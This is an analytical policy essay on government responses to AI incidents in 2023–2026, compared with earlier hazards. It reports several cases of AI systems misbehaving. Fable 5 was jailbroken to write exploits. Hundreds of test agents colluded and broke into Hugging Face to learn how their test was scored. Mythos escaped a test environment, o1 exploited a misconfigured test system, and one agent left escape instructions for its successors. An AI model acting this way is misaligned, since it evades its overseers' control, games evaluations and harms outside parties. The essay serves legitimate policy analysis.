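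Twelve cases are too few to establish that as a rule, and they are not a random sample. They were chosen because they are well documented and cited in arguments about overcorrection, which favours hazards that ended in a dramatic response. Ten abrupt responses in twelve is therefore surely too high a rate for hazards in general, as the studies of 85 countries and fifty states suggest. Several of the dates and verdicts also depend on judgment, particularly the year of the warning for reactor accidents.

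## How have governments responded to AI so far?

Governments are still responding to AI, and the United States has already changed direction several times. In 2023 a Democratic president ordered companies to report on their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A Republican president revoked that order in 2025, and in June 2026 his administration forced two models off the market three days after their release. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of such models.

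### From ChatGPT to California's law

The European Union was already writing an AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a draft that sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The draft had few rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. Legislators added rules for these general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, providers have had to document such models. Providers of the most powerful ones, by default those that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

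President Biden acted sooner, in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. His order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on the training of their largest models and share the results of safety tests. The requirements were procedural and cost companies little. The 2024 Republican platform nevertheless called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

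California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow written safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size rather than their use and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked for the expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which kept the safety plans but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their plans and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. California passed this milder law without a disaster to prompt it.

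### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave selected firms early access so they could repair their own software first. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), major companies in that group warned officials that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

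The Trump administration had treated safety rules mostly as a handicap in its race with China. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change of approach. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and proposed that companies prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must. People close to Silicon Valley objected, and Trump backed away from one draft order before signing another on June 2.

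Under that order, companies could volunteer a new model for government testing up to 30 days before releasing it widely. Several agencies were to set up a clearinghouse where officials, technology companies and infrastructure operators such as power companies and hospitals would find and repair vulnerabilities. The order came quickly, two months after the warning, but it was mild. It ruled out any mandatory federal licence and left each company to decide whether to release its model.

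### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called the administration about a "jailbreak" its researchers had found, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it a 90-minute deadline.

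Shortly after 5 p.m., the US government put both models under export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. The directive covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality as they used the service.

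The US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models came ten days after an order that made government review voluntary. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the block the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have covered the most powerful closed models as a class, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

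Officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that customers first needed government clearance.

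The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. A week later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general sale on July 9, after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch: "No such permission is required or granted." That accurately describes the June 2 order, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models within a day, so it had little reason to risk refusing to cooperate.

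### Was the export order an overcorrection?

The government had grounds for alarm. Amazon's warning was more believable because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban. Officials had also heard for two months that models at the level of Mythos could endanger infrastructure, and one official told Axios that any model that capable had to wait until the government's own systems were ready. A source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the ban would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

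Anthropic answered that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software normally ask.

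Anthropic was defending its own product, and it had shown Moussouris the report. But the outcome supports their view. The company trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests, and the government then lifted the controls. If officials had believed that Fable exposed the full abilities of Mythos, blocking one technique would hardly have satisfied them.

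Whether the order passes the cost test depends heavily on this point. Suppose that eighteen days without the models cost Anthropic and its customers only $100 million, because the company's older models stayed available. Suppose also that officials feared an attack like NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did about $10 billion of damage. The order would break even if it cut the chance of such an attack during those eighteen days by one percentage point. If attacks of that size happen once a decade, the ordinary chance in any eighteen days is about half a percent, so Fable would have had to triple it. A model that let any user hack like an expert might do that, but one that only matched what competitors already offered could not.

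On the evening of June 12, officials did not know which of these they were dealing with, so a pause of a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. The nationality ban was much harder to justify, because it cut off allies and Anthropic's own staff but did nothing to stop an American with bad intentions. It also lasted well beyond the time needed to repeat a handful of prompts on other models. The order was probably an overcorrection in its form and length, though a short halt might not have been.

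Some observers suspected motives other than national security, and Combs (2026) raises this possibility in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* The administration had been quarrelling with the company for some time over how the government could use its models. Officials also restricted OpenAI within two weeks, which is evidence against that suspicion. However, they gave OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. The government published no standard for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference came from the risk or from each company's relationship with the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly complain that a process with unknown standards may reward good relations with the government as much as safety.

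The episode left companies unsure of the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Someone familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted Congress to define that power in a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

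### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next shock came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Other companies, including Anthropic, then disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests.

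By July 23, House members had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The administration had shown in June that it could already do something close to this with export controls, so the bill would mainly give the power a clearer legal basis. It would have helped with the break-in only if officials had learned in time what the agents were doing. The voluntary review set up in June had the same weakness, because it was tied to a model's public release and the harm occurred during testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had pointed out this gap a day before the bill appeared, warning that some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally.

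The response to the break-in was milder than the response to Amazon's report, even though the agents had attacked a real company and the jailbreak had apparently harmed nobody. Withdrawing a model is a visible, immediate response, but by the time the public learned of the break-in there was nothing left to withdraw. The strongest measures came from authorities using existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News linked the subpoenas to safety incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

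### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House called the main AI companies together on August 4 to settle how the voluntary review would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end the confusion over frontier models, and notes that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the result. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the administration had decided to share the framework only with a select group of companies.

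Secrecy about some details makes sense, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them. The case for hiding the outline of the process, such as which models qualify and who makes the decisions, seems weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocacy groups sent to the president in September, asked him to publish the framework and develop it openly. NIH also wrote its recombinant DNA guidelines without a statute, but anyone could read them and dispute the evidence behind each revision, which nobody outside the select group can do with the AI framework.

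On September 29, nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later, Trump signed an executive order (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The order concerned terminology and requires federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The companies signed a separate accord with the administration that day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The vice president presented the voluntary accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

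Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and public groups (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Within about two months, it had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier. No AI statute backs the deadline, so it is not clear what would happen to a company that missed it. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July.

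Most recently, the National Security Agency applied pressure without issuing a rule. In early December it urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses that their models had found. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced tighter access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause.

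### Congress

Every federal measure on frontier models so far has come from the executive branch. Officials can issue an export control letter under their existing legal authority, while a bill has to get through committees and both chambers, usually with sixty votes in the Senate. Congress did pass a narrower law in 2025 against publishing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, tried to negotiate a safety bill for frontier models in 2026. On the day of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz still hoped for a vote between the election and the start of the new Congress.

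The U.S. House of Representatives did no better. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced *The FRONTIER Act* to create federal oversight of frontier AI, but Democrat Lori Trahan led the revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. By December 4, it was one of three serious bills, alongside the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Any bill that does not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, must be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

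Congress's delay did not spare companies from regulation in 2026, as the White House improvised rules that they could neither read nor easily challenge. Investors such as Marc Andreessen still make a reasonable case for the delay. They think that most of the dangers are hypothetical and that rules would slow American companies without any benefit. If they are right, Congress has avoided a mistake that would be difficult to undo. But even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of most AI rules, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were more real than most.

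### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the strongest law and has been slow to use it. On August 2, 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meanwhile, an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

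In 2025, more than forty European chief executives asked the EU to pause its AI Act. The Commission justified a delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, while digital rights groups saw it as a retreat under industry pressure. Both sides had a case. Companies would have wasted effort on rules they didn't know how to meet, but the EU had already had several years to write the standards.

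The July break-in will be the first serious test of the newer powers. Reuters cited a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, Europe's law has the same gap as the American review, despite years of drafting.

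Britain acted early on AI but has not imposed binding rules on developers. It held the first international summit on frontier AI in November 2023 and founded an institute to test models with their developers' agreement. Anthropic had the institute test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In 2024 the government promised a law for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by December 2026. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants Britain to pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reports that he put such principles ahead of a British bill.

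China was the fastest to adopt binding rules. Its measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and companies must register services that could influence public opinion before launching them. But these rules mostly restrict what chatbots may say, and the government has only recently taken an interest in more extreme dangers. In November 2026 its planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

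International talks have not brought these approaches closer together. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met with AI executives in France, and all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first dialogue on governing AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* concludes that the summits showed the two countries moving further apart.

### Late, sudden, reversed

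| Date | Government | Action | Binding on companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Rules for generative AI | Yes | In force |
| October 2023 | US | Reports on the largest models | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU | AI Act | Yes, in stages | High-risk duties postponed |
| September 2025 | California | SB 53 | Yes | In force |
| June 2, 2026 | US | Review before release | No | Framework agreed but secret |
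| June 12, 2026 | US | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Lifted on June 30 |
| June 2026 | US | Limits on GPT-5.6 | Formally no | Ended in July |
| July 2026 | US House | AI Kill Switch Act | If passed | Not passed |
| September 2026 | US | Accord with companies | No | In place |
| By December 2026 | US | External auditors | Unclear | Due December 31 |

Whether the response was late depends on the hazard. For hacking with AI, Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to carry out most of a hacking campaign can reasonably be taken as the credible warning. The export order followed seven months later, which is quick compared with the older cases. For AI agents that break out of their tests, the warning came earlier. In September 2024 OpenAI disclosed that its model o1, during a hacking exercise, had found a misconfigured part of the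 test system and used it to get the answer. More than two years later, no federal rule clearly required American companies to contain their tests, although the EU and California had made companies assess such risks and report serious incidents.

Measuring delay to the first binding rule makes the United States look better than it deserves. The 2023 order, which required companies to share safety test results, came before both warnings, so by this measure there was no delay. But the government had revoked the order and had no such rule in force by the time the predicted events happened. The revocation cannot have been a response to new evidence that the models were safe, since capabilities were rising quickly. It also deprived officials of a routine source of information, and they had to improvise a replacement in June 2026.

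The American response in 2026 was sudden, but it does not quite fit the definition of an abrupt response, which requires many binding measures. Since ChatGPT's release, the federal government has clearly imposed three such measures on frontier models: the 2023 reporting rule, a January 2025 rule that never took effect, and the June 2026 export controls. Only the export controls followed the announcement of Mythos, and the government withdrew them after eighteen days. Almost everything else in 2026 was a request, an agreement or a bill.

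## What does this history predict for AI?

People who work on AI policy had disagreed for years about whether governments would react to the first serious AI incidents with panic or indifference. The events of 2026 partly test these predictions, although no incident that year did harm on the scale of the older cases.

### Does waiting lead to bad rules?

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. It argued that further delay risked "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress and still fail to prevent harm. The company wanted a law requiring developers to publish safety plans and test results. The eighteen months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. The US government had no binding rule for such models, and two months later it improvised one that cut off access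 for allies and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The prediction was good, but Anthropic was not a neutral forecaster. The article calls the company's own safety policy a prototype for regulation. David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would favour it, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain that delay could cause harm because officials without evaluators, standards or legal powers in place can only crack down on a dangerous model or put up with it. Companies can repair software flaws within weeks, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, so a model that helped people make biological weapons would leave officials with fewer choices than Mythos did. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also predicted in July that security agencies would step in and bring their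 habits of secrecy. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead his Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

The fear that companies would conceal dangers has so far proved only partly right. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic then searched its records and reported break-ins by its own models.

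The older cases give little evidence that delay in itself makes responses excessive. Among the twelve compared earlier, delayed responses were excessive less often than prompt ones. Lack of capacity is a better explanation for excessive responses. Britain locked down in March 2020 partly because it could not test and trace enough people, and it would have faced the same choice a few weeks earlier.

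### Would a warning shot change anything?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares used governments' response to COVID-19 to predict how they would handle AI. The pandemic killed millions, and hardly anyone outside a few laboratories benefits from making viruses more dangerous, yet governments kept funding this research. Soares concluded that they would do no better with AI, where the financial incentives to continue are far stronger.

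His main example is weaker now because the United States barred federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in July 2026. But the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it covers one government's funding, not all the world's laboratories. If an AI disaster took that long to produce a rule, the technology would be very different by then.

Some replies to Soares questioned the inference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, pointed out that COVID-19 is a single case and that governments can handle a harder problem better than an easier one. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which makes AI hard to ban. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had never expected much from governments and hoped that a warning shot would change how the leading companies behave.

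Eli Lifland, a forecaster, roughly estimated a 75 percent chance that a warning shot would happen, a 50 percent chance that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to get the plan adopted, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then turn a catastrophe into a good outcome. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.7 percent. If the events of 2026 count as the warning shot, the first figure becomes 100 percent, but the total rises only to about 0.9 percent. The total is low mainly because of the last figure, which reflects how hard it is to make AI safe even with a plan in place. People can therefore agree with Soares that warning shots would not save the world and still expect them to change a great deal of policy.

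There is little evidence about how companies respond. After the July break-in, Nvidia launched an industry alliance on security, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until safeguards are ready. When Platformer asked whether the model in the break-in qualified, OpenAI did not respond.

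Anton Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives more specific reasons for doubt. Near misses seldom make national news. Investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after the public has lost interest. The first incident to get attention may concern a minor problem, such as faked videos, and bring in the wrong experts. Leicht also thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians then take positions that later shocks hardly change. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the border forts France built to stop another First World War, which German forces went around in 1940.

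Near misses counted for more in 2026 than Leicht expected. The White House acted because of what Mythos could do, before anyone had reported a disaster. Leicht's Maginot comparison held up better at first, because the review set up in June did not cover internal testing, where the July break-in happened. But officials later went beyond that review. When the Super Intelligence Force started work in October, it told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The SAFE AI Act, published as a draft in December, would have the government test models before companies use them internally, as Hashim and colleagues describe.

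His point about missed signals has the most support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists incidents that drew little reaction. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that Mythos had escaped from a test environment. On July 1, researchers reported what may be the first ransomware attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

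The essay suggests that the July break-in got attention because the companies said it mattered, whereas small security firms had reported most of the others. That probably explains part of the difference, but the incident was also more serious, since OpenAI's models had found and used a previously unknown flaw, and Mythos had already alarmed officials. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* makes a similar point about Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but the launch made them see what that meant, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

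### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also confuse warnings about what will happen unless people act with predictions of what will happen. Before 2000, for instance, many people predicted that computers would fail when the date changed, and programmers prevented most of the trouble by repairing the code.

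The idea concerns the average forecast, so a few disasters that people sleepwalked into cannot refute it. It is also hard to confirm, because many of the dire predictions that failed were never credible, and their failure provides no evidence about human foresight.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the safety-testing company Apollo Research, wrote a scenario in which a medical AI hacked a large cluster of computers and news coverage soon faded, as it would after an oil spill. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, whereas harm from a new and fast-improving technology would make them fear that worse was coming. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, sided with Schubert and criticised safety advocates for assuming an "inattentive humanity".

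The July break-in resembled Hobbhahn's scenario, and people did not forget it. Within two weeks, the leaders of a House subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. California sued in November. Hobbhahn told Kahn and Forlini that the hack should be "a wake-up call".

Schubert was therefore right about attention, but attention has produced little law. Barnett had cited President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, as evidence that society would respond. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,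 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

Barnett's main forecast, which is still unresolved, was a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty rules than about a lack of rules. He cited a 1998 copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for lawful purposes and that some people think discouraged computer security research.

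### Whom does a shock empower?

When George W. Bush ran for president in 2000, he called for a "humble" foreign policy and criticised nation-building. Some Republicans had urged the removal of Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, since the late 1990s, but they were one faction among several in the new administration. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had no connection to Iraq, but they made this faction's general view, that hostile states and terrorists threatened the United States, much more persuasive. Vice President Dick Cheney feared that the next attack would use biological or nuclear weapons. The administration argued for war, much of the public came to support it, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons cited to justify the invasion.

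A shock can therefore lead to measures that have little to do with the event, if a faction already wants them and the event seems to prove that faction right. Studies have found that Republican legislatures responded to mass shootings by loosening gun laws. For AI, an attack by terrorists who had used a chatbot might empower people whose main concern is machines escaping human control, or officials who want the government to run the most powerful models. Even well-intended measures could be carried out badly. The American occupation disbanded the Iraqi army within weeks, which helped to start an insurgency.

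In the spring of 2026, advocates of light regulation had the most influence in Washington. Security officials gained influence after Mythos but have not won outright. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Cabinet factions so divided that the new task force's first job was to reconcile them. Industry also kept its influence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up their own body to write safety standards. The comparison with Iraq would be closer after an attack that killed thousands, when fewer people would dare to disagree.

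### Is alarm the real danger?

Joe Buccino (2026), a retired US Army colonel, argued in RealClearWorld in February that panic about AI was damaging policy. He complained that people who warn of catastrophe rarely say how it would happen. In his view, their warnings leave Congress to choose between doom and utopia, and help companies claim that only AI developers understand AI well enough to regulate it. He wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, such as transport and medicine.

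A Lawfare article about the July break-in uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. It suggests that OpenAI used the attack to its advantage, not that the company staged it.

Buccino was right that vague warnings are of little use to legislators. The June export order also supports him, because officials seem to have reacted more strongly to Amazon's report than its contents justified. But he also wrote that AI "has no agency" and that its risks come from misuse, poor testing and bad incentives. Five months later, poor containment helped cause the break-in, but the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Agencies for transport or medicine would have had no authority over a test inside OpenAI. The warnings companies most needed in 2025 were specific ones about containing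 agents, but few people acted on them.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A shock in one country can also lead to a treaty. This seems more likely when an existing institution can bring governments together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments want compatible things, and a solution is ready. The table applies these five conditions to AI and to three earlier cases.

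| | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | WHO | None with both expertise and standing |
| Clear cause | Yes | Suspected, then confirmed | Origin disputed | Clear in July, often unclear |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little so far |
| Governments aligned | On warning neighbours | Mostly, by 1987 | No | No |
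| Solution ready | Duty to notify | Phased cuts | Vaccines, but no terms for sharing | Incident reports, in part |
| Result | Two conventions in five months | Protocol in 28 months | Treaty not yet open for signature | None |

AI doesn't fully meet any of the five conditions. The list deserves caution, though, because it comes from a few famous cases whose outcomes everyone already knew, and with so few cases, five conditions can explain almost any result. The conditions also overlap, since a clear cause makes it easier for governments to agree.

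The nuclear cases suggest that institutions can build up over time. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an inspection institute. It led to no treaty, but after Chernobyl the world's operators copied it when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. An AI body that looks weak today might likewise serve as a model later.

The easiest agreement on AI would probably be a duty to notify other governments when a dangerous system escapes or an attack spreads, like the first convention adopted after Chernobyl. Even that would require governments to agree on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, classify and analyse AI incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed triggers for international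 action against real incidents, which it describes as the first such test. It cites European financial rules that count small computer failures with the same root cause together, so that they can set off an alarm that none would set off alone.

### How AI differs from earlier hazards

AI changes faster than any of the earlier hazards did. Negotiators could spend two years on the Montreal treaty because CFCs did not change between 1985 and 1987. Anthropic's 2024 article reports that in one year models went from solving 2 percent of a standard set of software problems to solving 49 percent. Eighteen months later the company had a model that could threaten critical infrastructure. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after it passed.

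Outsiders could also study the earlier hazards for themselves. Molina and Rowland worked at a university, and British scientists measured the ozone over Antarctica with their own instruments. With AI, the developers hold most of the evidence, so governments must rely on companies that have reasons both to hide dangers and to exaggerate them. In their August letter, the attorneys general cited reports of warning signs inside OpenAI before the break-in, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions of itself on how to escape. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026) called the episode evidence of a huge blind spot in AI policy.

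Establishing the cause of an AI incident will often be harder than it was at Chernobyl in 1986, when nobody doubted which reactor had exploded. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, for example. An attack that AI made possible may look like the work of a skilled gang, and officials may respond with stricter security rules for banks or power companies without regulating the AI models.

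AI's private benefits are larger and harder to replace than those of the earlier technologies. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but AI has no substitute, even for defending against AI. Kahn and Forlini report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to fight off the July attack because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told them that a government that restricts such tools takes on a duty to defend the people left without them.

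Countries also have more to lose from restraint when they are rivals. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty lost customers, but a country might gain a military lead by refusing to join an AI treaty. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at a September 30 hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China that lead.

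Some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, which may be its most important difference from the earlier cases. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. In every earlier case, governments could learn from an accident and write better rules afterwards. They could not do that if an AI system escaped human control for good. Barnett thinks such an escape is unlikely to be the first sign of trouble, because models improve gradually and will fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. The break-ins of 2026 support his view, since the companies regained control each time, but they are reassuring only if later failures resemble them closely enough for the same defences to work.

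Leicht adds in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that shocks may arrive too close together for politicians to tell which ones matter. On this view, the worst time to write rules for a superhuman system would be while AI was also destroying jobs and upsetting relations between states.

### What to expect after the next incident

Secrecy, unclear causes and large profits make governments more likely to neglect AI's hazards until something frightens officials. After that, speed, rivalry and the risk of permanent harm make a panicked response more likely. The response will therefore probably depend heavily on what kind of incident comes first.

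| Incident | Likely response | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An identified model kills people or shuts down an essential service for days | A binding US order against that model or developer within a month, and a law within a year | No binding order within three months, or no law within a year |
| A visible incident with little lasting harm | Hearings, lawsuits and voluntary commitments | A binding federal rule for all frontier developers within six months |
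| Diffuse harm, such as many thefts with some help from AI | Rules for the industries attacked, but none for developers for at least two years | A new duty on developers within a year, with the diffuse harm as its main reason |
| Attributable harm in several countries | An agreement on notification within a year | A treaty limiting AI development within two years, or no agreement after two |

The safest prediction is that officials would act quickly after an AI disaster that killed people, since they took less than a day to block Fable over a report that involved no victims. Their order would probably restrict more than the danger required, as the June order did, and they would lift parts of it within a year. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 within a year of the scandals that prompted them, and in both cases a bill already existed, as three AI bills do now. But if the SAFE AI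 Act passed a year after a disaster, most of its measures would not take effect for another year and a half.

The prediction about diffuse harm rests on weaker evidence, mainly the quiet reaction to the Mexican thefts and the years it took to restrict virus research after COVID-19. It covers only responses to incidents, but legislators can also act without an incident, as they did in California and the European Union, and a new Congress might do so in 2027.

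The prediction about notification is the least certain because it assumes that both the United States and China would want to be told. The prediction would be more likely to fail if each suspected the other of causing the harm.

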